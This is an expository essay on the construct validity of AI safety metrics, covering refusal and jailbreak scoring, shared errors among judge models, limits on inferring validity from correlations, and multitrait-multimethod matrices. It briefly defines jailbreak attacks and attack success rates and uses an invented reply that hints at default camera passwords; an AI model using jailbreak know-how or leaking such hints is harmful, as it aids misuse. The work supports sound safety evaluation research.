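# Construct validity of AI safety metrics: what agreement with older metrics leaves untested

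## Safety scores and the constructs they claim to measure

An AI safety metric is a number that summarizes how a language model responds to harmful requests, or to harmless requests that resemble them. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that developers publish these numbers when they release a model, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and regulators have begun to include them in risk assessments. Evaluators cannot observe harmfulness or a disposition to refuse directly, so they infer it from the model's replies. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its intended attribute. Builders of a new metric often defend it by showing that it correlates with an older one, but how much that correlation supports the new metric depends on what each of them measures.

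Whether a reply counts as safe can be open to interpretation, as an invented case shows. A user asks how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information about a neighbor. The reply opens with "I can't help with spying on anyone" and then explains, without giving steps or naming tools, that many cameras still have their factory password and that footage shows when a house is empty.

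A phrase-matching rule would probably count this reply as a refusal. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for instance, records a successful attack only if a reply contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases, does not begin with a provider's block or error message, and is at least ten characters long. The scoring rule of ForbiddenQuestions, a published set of prompts that usage policies forbid, labels a reply unsafe if it provides some level of answer, and this one does. StrongREJECT, another published test, gives refusals a zero and grades everything else from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing it is. It might give this reply about 0.4, unless its judge took the whole reply for a refusal. The same reply could therefore be scored as safe, unsafe, or somewhere in between, depending on the test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell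 read the prompts on which real scorers disagreed most and found that refusals that still explain were one of the recurring patterns.

The construct is the attribute of interest, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A metric is any number offered as a measure of that construct. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a procedure for scoring the replies. The scorer is that whole procedure (judge, instructions, rubric, scale and threshold). The judge is the part that decides whether a reply is unsafe, and it can be a person, a phrase list, a trained classifier or another language model. A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

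A jailbreak rewords or wraps a harmful request so that a model answers what it would normally decline. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) describes an attack J that turns a harmful question q into a prompt p = J(q). The target model M produces a response r = M(p), and an evaluator maps the pair (q, r) to a verdict. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which that verdict is "success". A harmfulness score grades the reply, for example from 1 to 5. Both depend on the scorer as well as the model, and the choice of scorer can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two models each answer 100 harmful prompts, some with flat refusals, some with mixed replies like the one about cameras, and some with full compliance, which the graded scorer rates at 1.

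| | Flat refusals | Mixed replies | Full compliance | Phrase matching | Any answer counts | Mean graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 0.22 |
| Model B | 75 | 10 | 15 | 15% | 25% | 0.19 |

Model A looks safer under phrase matching and Model B looks safer under the other two scorers, though all three grade the same replies. Adding more prompts would not settle which model is safer. Evaluators need to specify which attribute the score should reflect, then show that it does.

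### What validity means

Psychologists met this difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what should be investigated before a test is published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the committee's main innovation, construct validity. When testers accept some outside measure as a criterion, they validate the test by correlating it with that measure. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block test cares whether it predicts something useful, not whether they can manipulate blocks. Construct validation is for cases where no available criterion is fully adequate. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

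In Cronbach and Meehl's worked example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating needs no further defense. If someone interprets it as a measure of proneness to anxiety, though, other interpretations are also possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further results can then support or weaken the anxiety interpretation. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and close to zero with social class and vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the positive ones because they make the ambition interpretation hard to defend. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network. An interpretation of a test is justified when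 the test's results match what the network predicts.

Two of their remarks apply directly to safety metrics. The first is that the criterion may be no better than the test. If a psychiatrist calls a patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, the rating is based on one more fallible sample of behavior, and a correlation with it shows only that the test and the rating reflect some common factor. The second is that a new measure can become better than the one first used to validate it. People came to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch, but they no longer check thermometers by hand.

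They also treated validity as a matter of degree and showed how correlations can set bounds on it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance (the part of the differences in scores that is not random error) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share is then between 36 and 84 percent, which is a wide range even though a correlation of 0.60 seems respectable. The lower bound fails if the test and the laboratory problem also share something unrelated to creativity.

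Later theorists shifted the emphasis from the test to how people use it. In 1989, Samuel Messick combined the various "validities" of the earlier literature into a single judgment about whether evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on a score. He included the social consequences of testing in that judgment. From 1992 on, Michael Kane treated validation as an argument in which evaluators state the interpretation and intended use of a score, lay out the steps that connect the score to both, and test the weakest steps. On this view, a score has no validity in itself, and the same score can support one claim but not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Success on International Math Olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human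 expert.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected this approach in *The Concept of Validity* and left correlations and consequences out of their definition. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

If "harmlessness" is only a convenient name for largely unrelated habits, such as declining to write malware and declining to reproduce song lyrics, a harmlessness score might still serve some narrow use under Kane's account, such as screening out the worst models. Under Borsboom's account, it measures no attribute, however well it correlates with other harmlessness scores. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) start from Borsboom's existence condition in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, their audit of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The professional testing bodies side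 with Messick and Kane, whose definition seems more workable for most decisions about AI models. But Borsboom's causal condition is a more demanding guide to research, because it points toward experiments that change the attribute and check whether the score changes. Cronbach and Meehl also ranked experimental intervention above simple retesting.

The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014, recognize five sources of evidence. For a metric of refusal they come to roughly this:

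- Test content: whether the prompts sample the range of harmful requests that the construct covers, or mainly the ones that were easy to write.
- Response processes: whether a model declines because of what the user wants or because of one alarming word, and whether the judge applies its rubric or reacts to an apologetic tone.
- Internal structure: whether the items hang together as the theory predicts. Consistency alone proves little. Cronbach and Meehl cite a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item.
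- Relations to other variables: convergent evidence (different measures of the same construct agree), discriminant evidence (measures of different constructs do not agree more than theory predicts) and the prediction of outcomes. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, puts the convergent and discriminant evidence side by side.
- Consequences of testing: a company that trains its models against a phrase-matching score may end up with models that apologize more and withhold no more.

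A correlation with an older metric supplies convergent evidence and nothing else on this list.

### From a concept to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a related four-level scheme from political science to AI. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which states what observable things count and how they add up. The instrument is the set of tools that does the counting, such as classifiers, annotation guidelines and scoring rules. The measurement is the resulting number. The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups; the right-hand column below applies the scheme to refusal.

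| Level | Demeaning text | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the ways in which text might demean any social group | Everything people mean when they say that a model "refused" |
| Systematized concept | Occurrences of listed patterns, such as equating chosen groups with animals or diseases | The reply withholds all information that would advance the harmful goal |
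| Instrument | Trained annotators, written guidelines, a rule for adding the counts | A judge model with a rubric and a threshold |
| Measurement | The total count for a set of outputs | 332 refusals on 400 prompts |

The separation matters because people can argue about a definition without understanding the code that implements it. Members of a demeaned group might object, as happened in the researchers' own work, that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks of stereotyping, define stereotypes only at a high level, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

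Phrase matching and the any-answer rule disagree on the camera reply because they use different systematized concepts of an unsafe reply, so a better judge model would not make them agree. If two scorers were both designed to detect specific harmful detail and still disagreed on that reply, at least one would be a faulty instrument. The scores would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs a written definition of what each metric measures to tell a difference in meaning from an error.

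### How benchmark builders validate their scores

Safety benchmarks often define what they measure thinly or not at all. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and coded each for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how its scores relate to the real world. Only 38 percent ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Pass/fail proportions are the main or only metric in 79 percent, 68 percent test isolated single-turn exchanges, and 81 percent cover only known risks with predetermined triggers. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Ninety-four percent acknowledge uncertainty, typically through disclaimers.

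Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because a set of prompts stands in for safety and a number stands in for the replies to those prompts. Builders seldom check how the scale relates to events outside the test, so halving a toxicity score may not halve anyone's exposure to harm. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats its exact counts as indicative, but the gaps are too large to depend on a few coding decisions. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. All five said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations, and only one regularly updated his own benchmark.

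*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on validation itself. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially modified one. Most of these concern capabilities such as reasoning or coding, while 8.1 percent concern alignment. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so individual percentages should be read as approximate.

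Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent define what they set out to measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8 percent) concern contested notions, and the reviewers give harmlessness as an example. Some evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4 percent of the papers, though an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted could be enough to count. Only 16.0 percent use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar phenomena appear in 35.2 percent of the papers, comparisons with a human baseline in 32.4 percent, and comparisons with a more realistic setting in 31.2 percent.

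## What agreement with an older metric can and cannot show

Agreement with an older metric shows that a new metric is valid only when the new metric correlates very highly with the older one and the older one correlates very highly with what it is meant to measure. Suppose a team builds a new harmfulness score, runs it on 20 models and reports that it correlates 0.8 with a score that other evaluators already trust. The team concludes that the new score also tracks how harmful the models' replies are and can replace the old one. That conclusion may be wrong even if the old score tracks harmfulness and the new score tracks the old one.

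Psychologists argued over a version of this question in the 1950s. Charles Spiker and Boyd McCandless had proposed that once a new test predicts scores on a well-established one, testers may credit the new test with the older test's predictive record. Cronbach and Meehl replied that such inferences are accurate only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36 percent of the variance in each score unexplained by the other, so it falls well short of that standard unless much of the unexplained variance is measurement noise.

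Even a perfect correlation would not make two scores interchangeable, because correlation ignores their level. If the old score gives three models attack success rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent and the new one gives 20, 40 and 60 percent, the correlation is 1. A company that releases no model that scores above 25 percent would release all three under the old score and one under the new. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gives a real example. It compared several judge models by their average grades for 12 AI systems. Stricter judges lowered the share of answers that reached the pass mark of 50 out of 100, but the order of the systems stayed much the same.

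### Inference through a third variable

How much two correlations reveal about a third is a matter of algebra. Let a be the correlation between the new score N and the old score O, and b the correlation between the old score and the target T, the attribute that evaluators care about. Rescale all three to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then split N and T into a part that O predicts and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with O:

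N = aO + √(1 − a²) U

T = bO + √(1 − b²) V

U and V are the leftovers, also rescaled to standard deviation 1. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

r(N, T) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · r(U, V)

The correlation between the leftovers can be anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the values of a and b. The new score's correlation with the target therefore lies between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this proof and shows that both limits can be reached.

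| r(new, old) | r(old, target) | Lowest r(new, target) | Highest r(new, target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the product and the square root are both 0.48, so the new score's correlation with the target can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. A tutorial on the statistics site R-bloggers, *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, gives the rule that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1, and here they add up to exactly 1.

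Two new scores can agree equally well with an old one even if only one of them tracks harmfulness, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old score equals 0.6 times true harmfulness plus 0.8 times bluntness, meaning a tendency to answer without apology, and that bluntness is unrelated to harmfulness. One team builds a score that measures only bluntness. It correlates 0.8 with the old score and zero with harmfulness. Another team builds a score equal to 0.96 times harmfulness plus 0.28 times bluntness, which correlates 0.96 with harmfulness. Its correlation with the old score is also 0.8 (0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28), so both teams would report the same evidence of validity.

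In practice nobody knows b, the old score's correlation with the target, because nobody observes the target directly. But the bound can still be used to calculate how high b would have to be. If a new score correlates 0.8 with an old one and its builders want a guarantee that it correlates at least 0.5 with harmfulness, the old score must correlate about 0.92 with harmfulness, a figure few builders could defend for any safety metric in use.

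The worst case is not typical, though. The LessWrong post also proves that if the three variables are "generic", meaning random directions in a high-dimensional space, the leftovers are uncorrelated on average and the expected correlation is the product ab. For 0.8 and 0.6 that is 0.48, which is some support for the new score. This support weakens with each link when builders validate each metric against the one before it, and three links of 0.8 leave an expected correlation of 0.51. Commenters on the post also point out that the product is a sensible estimate only for someone who knows nothing about what drives the correlations. Evaluators usually know something about this. If the new score uses the same judge model as the old one, or a similar rubric, the two probably share errors as well.

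### Errors that two metrics share

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, gives a simple model of shared error. An anchor is an external reference, such as a set of human ratings or an accepted benchmark, against which evaluators check a panel of language-model judges. Each judge's score is

J = t + c + e

where t is the true quality of the reply, c is an error common to all the judges and e is an error peculiar to one judge. The anchor's score is

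A = t + λc + u

where u is the anchor's own error and λ is the amount of the judges' common error that has leaked into the anchor. An anchor with λ = 0 is clean. Leakage is easy to imagine if, say, the people who labeled the anchor also preferred long or apologetic replies.

Let t and c each have variance 1, and let e and u each have variance 0.5. A judge's variance is then 2.5, and its correlation with the truth is 1/√2.5, or 0.63. If the anchor is contaminated with λ = 1, its variance is also 2.5. The covariance between judge and anchor is 2 (1 from t and 1 from c), so their correlation is 2/2.5 = 0.80. With a clean anchor, the covariance falls to 1 and the anchor's variance to 1.5, so the correlation drops to 0.52. The same judge therefore correlates much less with the clean anchor, even though the clean anchor is the better reference, correlating 0.82 with the truth compared with 0.63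 for the contaminated one.

Adding judges has limited benefit because averaging reduces e but not c. In this example, the average of nine judges correlates 0.70 with the truth, and adding more could not raise the correlation above 0.71.

One study suggests that c can be very large for real judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored the answers against the majority answer of 100 people and found an average correlation φ of 0.39 between the models' errors. A standard formula from survey sampling, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), converts k judges with this correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is 2.2 for nine judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent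 for the best single judge and a predicted 94 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality.

On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may just be a minority reading. But even on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. None of Kohli's tasks was a harmfulness rating, but a separate test on choosing the better of two replies gave 2.0 votes, so the problem is at least not limited to sentence logic.

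Sunkavalli's paper asks whether evaluators can measure the contamination of an anchor instead of assuming it away. Under the model they can, with at least two judges and two anchors, neither of which has to be clean. Four quantities are observable:

- K, the covariance between two judges, equals var(t) + var(c).
- M₁ and M₂, the covariances of the judges with each anchor, equal var(t) + λ₁var(c) and var(t) + λ₂var(c).
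- P, the covariance between the two anchors, equals var(t) + λ₁λ₂var(c).

There are four unknowns as well, and the solution for the variance of true quality is

var(t) = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Suppose λ is 0.5 for one anchor and 0.2 for the other, with the variances as before. Then K = 2, M₁ = 1.5, M₂ = 1.2 and P = 1.1. The formula correctly gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the remaining unknowns follow by subtraction. The usual alternative is to assume that one anchor is uncontaminated and measure everything against it. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this gave badly wrong results when that anchor was contaminated. Once the correlation between its error and the judges' common error reached 0.6, the estimated correlation for the other anchor was about zero, although the true value was 0.5.

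The estimator breaks down when λ = 1 for either of the two anchors, because the denominator is then zero, and its estimates become very imprecise when λ is close to 1. The contaminated anchor in the earlier example has λ = 1 because it carries as much of the common error as the judges do, which makes it statistically equivalent to another judge.

A second error that affects judges but not anchors also biases the result. If only judges from the same developer share this error, an evaluator can avoid it by using only covariances between judges from different developers. If it comes from a prompt or rubric that all the judges share, no comparison within the panel can separate it from c, and Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator. Safety evaluators create this problem when they give several judges the same rubric. An error that affects every judge and anchor equally is mathematically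 indistinguishable from quality, so the formula counts it as quality.

When judges and anchors both use ordinal grades, such as 1 to 5, the same observed correlations can fit an error correlation of either 0.30 or 0.80, and adding more ordinal anchors does not help. With ordinal judges, the method needs at least three anchors with continuous scores.

Sunkavalli's preliminary test of whether the model fits checks that all pairs of judges have roughly the same covariance. Both real panels failed it. One was three people who had rated 431 stories, and the other was six language models from six providers that graded 499 answers to mathematics and science questions with known solutions. For the second panel, Sunkavalli constructed three artificial anchors whose errors correlated 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' common error. Applying the model anyway gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last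 of which is impossible for a correlation. Rescaling the judges with the answer key lowered the estimates to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, but an evaluator with an answer key would have little need for the method. For now, the model is more useful as an account of how agreement can mislead than as a working correction.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error has the opposite effect to shared error and makes agreement look too low. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not random, which researchers often estimate by correlating two runs of the same measure. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

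corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If a new score and an old one correlate 0.60 and their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, where 0.75 is the approximate square root of 0.80 × 0.70. Two scores this noisy would correlate only about 0.75 even if they measured exactly the same thing, so they would usually fall short if an evaluator required an observed correlation of 0.8.

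The result depends heavily on which reliability goes into the formula. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, starts from an observed correlation of 0.70 between ratings of still and moving images. The corrected value is 0.96 with a retest reliability of 0.73 for both, but 0.83 with another published reliability of 0.84. Safety evaluators could also estimate reliability in several ways, by rerunning the same prompts, drawing new ones or changing the judge, and each would give a different value.

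The correction is also unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation with realistic values from psychological tests of self-control. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error that accounts for uncertainty in both the reliabilities and the correlation. If the data in the example above came from 20 models and each reliability had a standard error of 0.05, the corrected value of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.20. Its 95 percent interval would run from roughly 0.4 to beyond 1, which is too wide to distinguish a close substitute from a loosely related measure.

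A more serious problem is that Spearman's formula assumes unrelated errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that some kinds of error inflate correlations instead of reducing them. In the anchor example, the common error c is systematic, so it recurs on every rerun, and rerunning the judge gives a reliability of 2/2.5 = 0.80. The contaminated anchor has the same reliability. Dividing their observed correlation of 0.80 by 0.80 gives a corrected correlation of exactly 1.00. An evaluator would correctly conclude that the judge and anchor measure the same thing, but half of what they both measure is error.

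### Why a better metric may agree less

If the old metric is flawed, a better metric can agree with it less than a worse one does. In the bluntness example, a perfect measure of harmfulness would correlate only 0.60 with the old score, while the measure of pure bluntness correlates 0.80. A team that chose between the two by their agreement with the old score would pick the bluntness measure, which is useless for measuring harmfulness.

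Intelligence testing is a benign example of a new measure coming to be trusted over the one used to validate it. According to Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments, and would have discarded it otherwise. By the 1950s, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists still trusted the test and looked for whatever was distorting the teachers' judgment or holding back the child's schoolwork.

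Other evidence has to justify such a reversal. For thermometers, the evidence was that different observers got the same readings and that melting points came out nearly constant. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why the instrument worked. A safety team whose new score disagrees with the old one needs similar evidence, for example that the new score more closely tracks harmful detail deliberately added to a reply. Without it, a low correlation is ambiguous. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the definition of the construct.

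Treating measures as interchangeable can be a problem even when they agree closely. Kevin Carlson and Andrew Herdman argue in *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results* (2010) that alternative measures of one construct rarely agree perfectly and that even modest gaps can affect a study's results.

### What independent methods add

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats agreement between independent methods as the ordinary way to validate a test. It places reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods, which shows reliability, to agreement between very different methods, which shows validity. Agreement between two judge models that apply the same rubric to the same replies is close to the reliability end. It would be much closer to the validity end if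 one of the judges were replaced by a chemist who checks whether the instructions in a reply would work.

If two metrics have errors that are unrelated to each other and to the target, the correlation between the metrics equals the product of their correlations with the target. Neither of these can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the correlation between the metrics. If the metrics correlate at 0.8, the new one must correlate with the target at 0.8 or higher. The general bound, which doesn't assume independent errors, allowed anything from 0 to 0.96 when the old metric correlated with the target at 0.6.

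Adding a third method whose errors are unrelated to those of the first two makes it possible to calculate how strongly each method correlates with their common target. Suppose the correlations are 0.56 between the first and second methods, 0.48 between the first and third, and 0.42 between the second and third. The first method's correlation with the target is then √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8, and the other two are 0.7 and 0.6. But calculating these three unknowns uses all three correlations, so none is left to test whether the errors really are unrelated, or whether the methods' common target is harmfulness rather than, say, the models' general capability. Evaluators have to use what they know about how the methods work to argue that the errors are unrelated.

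Builders can also fairly reply that they have nothing better to compare with. No one has a fully validated measure of harmlessness, and demanding that every metric be checked against a more authoritative one leads to what Cronbach and Meehl call "infinite frustration". So agreement with an imperfect predecessor is a reasonable place to start. It rules out some gross failures, such as a coding mistake that reverses the scale, and it gives some reason to expect that the metric is valid. I would object only that an agreement figure deserves about as much weight as the case for independence that comes with it, and that builders often supply only the figure.

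### Benchmark agreement testing

Researchers who build benchmarks for language models routinely make this kind of comparison, which Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. A builder finds models with scores on both a new benchmark and an established one, then correlates either the scores or the rankings. If the correlation exceeds some threshold, the builder says the benchmarks agree. Builders use high agreement to show that a new or cheaper benchmark captures what the old one did, and low agreement to show that a benchmark measures something new.

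Perlitz and colleagues examined more than 40 benchmarks, mostly of capabilities, with results for over 200 models, and found that arbitrary choices could decide the outcome of an agreement test. One such choice is the reference benchmark. Rankings from version 2 of AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, correlated 0.82 with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' replies, but 0.57 with those from MT-Bench, although researchers regard the two references as measuring similar abilities. The choice of models also matters. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models the team included, and agreement was lower among models of similar strength. The type of correlation affects the result too. A rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.70 corresponded to a score correlation (Pearson's r) of about 0.81, yet some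 researchers apply the same threshold to both.

The team recommends averaging several references into one, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and reporting agreement separately for wide and narrow ranges of model quality. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, it compares how well the new benchmark and other benchmarks agree with the same reference. The new benchmark passes if its agreement is no more than one standard deviation below the others' average. The team's software package, BenchBench, automates these steps, and a leaderboard ranks benchmarks by how well they agree with their peers. Together, the recommendations cut the standard deviation of the agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10.

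This improves consistency, but a consistent figure can still reflect error that the reference benchmarks share. Averaging them removes the errors particular to each and keeps the ones they have in common. If most existing benchmarks reward the same irrelevant feature, a better benchmark that avoids it will agree with them less than its peers do and may fail the relative threshold. Perlitz and colleagues warn against taking high agreement to mean that two benchmarks measure the same qualities, since strong models tend to do well at many tasks. They add that low agreement may only mean that one of the benchmarks is unreliable, and that careful construction by experts can sometimes be stronger evidence than agreement.

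The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025 under the title *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*. Later work has looked more closely at where agreement comes from. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) found that high correlations occurred mostly between benchmarks of the same family and question format, even though each family covered very diverse subjects. When the researchers instead compared benchmarks using models' ability to predict naturally occurring text, sharing a family or format made almost no difference. They concluded that performance scores may depend more on surface features such as format than agreement tests assume.

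*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool that takes a description of a use, such as answering questions about the Hindu religion, and retrieves relevant test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. Ten language-processing practitioners helped check that the items were relevant. Models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge could rank almost last on passage-completion items about the same religion. A third test of Hindu knowledge might therefore agree with one set and disagree with the other. The two sets differ in both format and the facts they cover, so their disagreement alone cannot show which difference matters. To find out, a researcher would have to test the same knowledge in both formats, for Hinduism and at least one other subject.

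## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix works

In the design that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, a researcher measures at least two attributes, which they called traits, and measures each by at least two methods. Testing two subjects in two formats each would be a small example. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations among all the scores. Campbell and Fiske regarded every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend partly on the attribute and partly on the procedure. A researcher cannot tell from a single correlation which of these two scores have in common. In this design, some pairs of scores share only a trait, some only a method and some neither, so the researcher can compare the correlations of these different kinds of pairs.

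Psychologists had suspected method effects for decades. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike noted that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He attributed this to a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. But his only evidence was that 0.63 seemed too high. The two traits might really be correlated, and ruling that out requires measuring them with a second method.

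### The matrix and its criteria

Suppose an evaluator tests many language models for three traits: jailbreak susceptibility, refusal of plain harmful requests, and the harmfulness of their replies. The evaluator scores each trait twice, once with phrase lists and once with a judge model, and reverses the refusal scores so that a higher score always means a less safe model. The correlations below are invented.

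| | Phrases: jailbreak | Phrases: refusal | Phrases: harm | Judge: jailbreak | Judge: refusal | Judge: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases: jailbreak | (0.58) | | | | | |
| Phrases: refusal | 0.24 | (0.58) | | | | |
| Phrases: harm | 0.24 | 0.24 | (0.58) | | | |
| Judge: jailbreak | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.15 | (0.58) | | |
| Judge: refusal | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.24 | (0.58) | |
| Judge: harm | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.24 | 0.24 | (0.58) |

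The numbers in parentheses form the reliability diagonal and are correlations between each score and a rerun of itself. The bold numbers, which Campbell and Fiske called the validity diagonal, are correlations between different measures of the same trait. The 0.24s are correlations between different traits scored by the same method, and the 0.15s are between scores that share neither trait nor method.

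Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading such a table:

1. The values on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to encourage further work.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each of them should also be higher than the correlations between that score and other traits measured by the same method.
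4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses. If refusal is closer to jailbreak susceptibility than to harmfulness under the phrase lists, it should be closer under the judge model too.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. The invented matrix meets all four, because 0.49 is higher than both 0.24 and 0.15, and every pair of traits is equally related.

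Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this seemingly obvious requirement. A harder requirement is that they also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up matrix, the scores for trait A from Methods 1 and 2 correlate 0.57. This is slightly higher than the 0.51 correlation between traits A and B under Method 1, but lower than the 0.68 correlation between them under Method 2. They thought that failure was typical of research on individual differences.

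The criteria only work if researchers apply the same methods to every trait. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) sorts nine metrics for language models into a table of traits and methods, but assigns each trait its own methods. The table therefore has no pairs of different traits measured by the same method, which are the pairs that expose method effects.

### Early results

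Campbell and Fiske collected matrices from earlier studies and described the result as "a rather sorry picture". In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of the ratings. But classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association measure of courtesy.

Another study interviewed 57 people about their attitudes toward their father, their boss and their peers. In the interviews, attitudes toward father and boss correlated 0.64, which on its own might have seemed to confirm that people have a general attitude toward authority. The study also measured the same attitudes with a checklist of traits, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss correlated −0.10.

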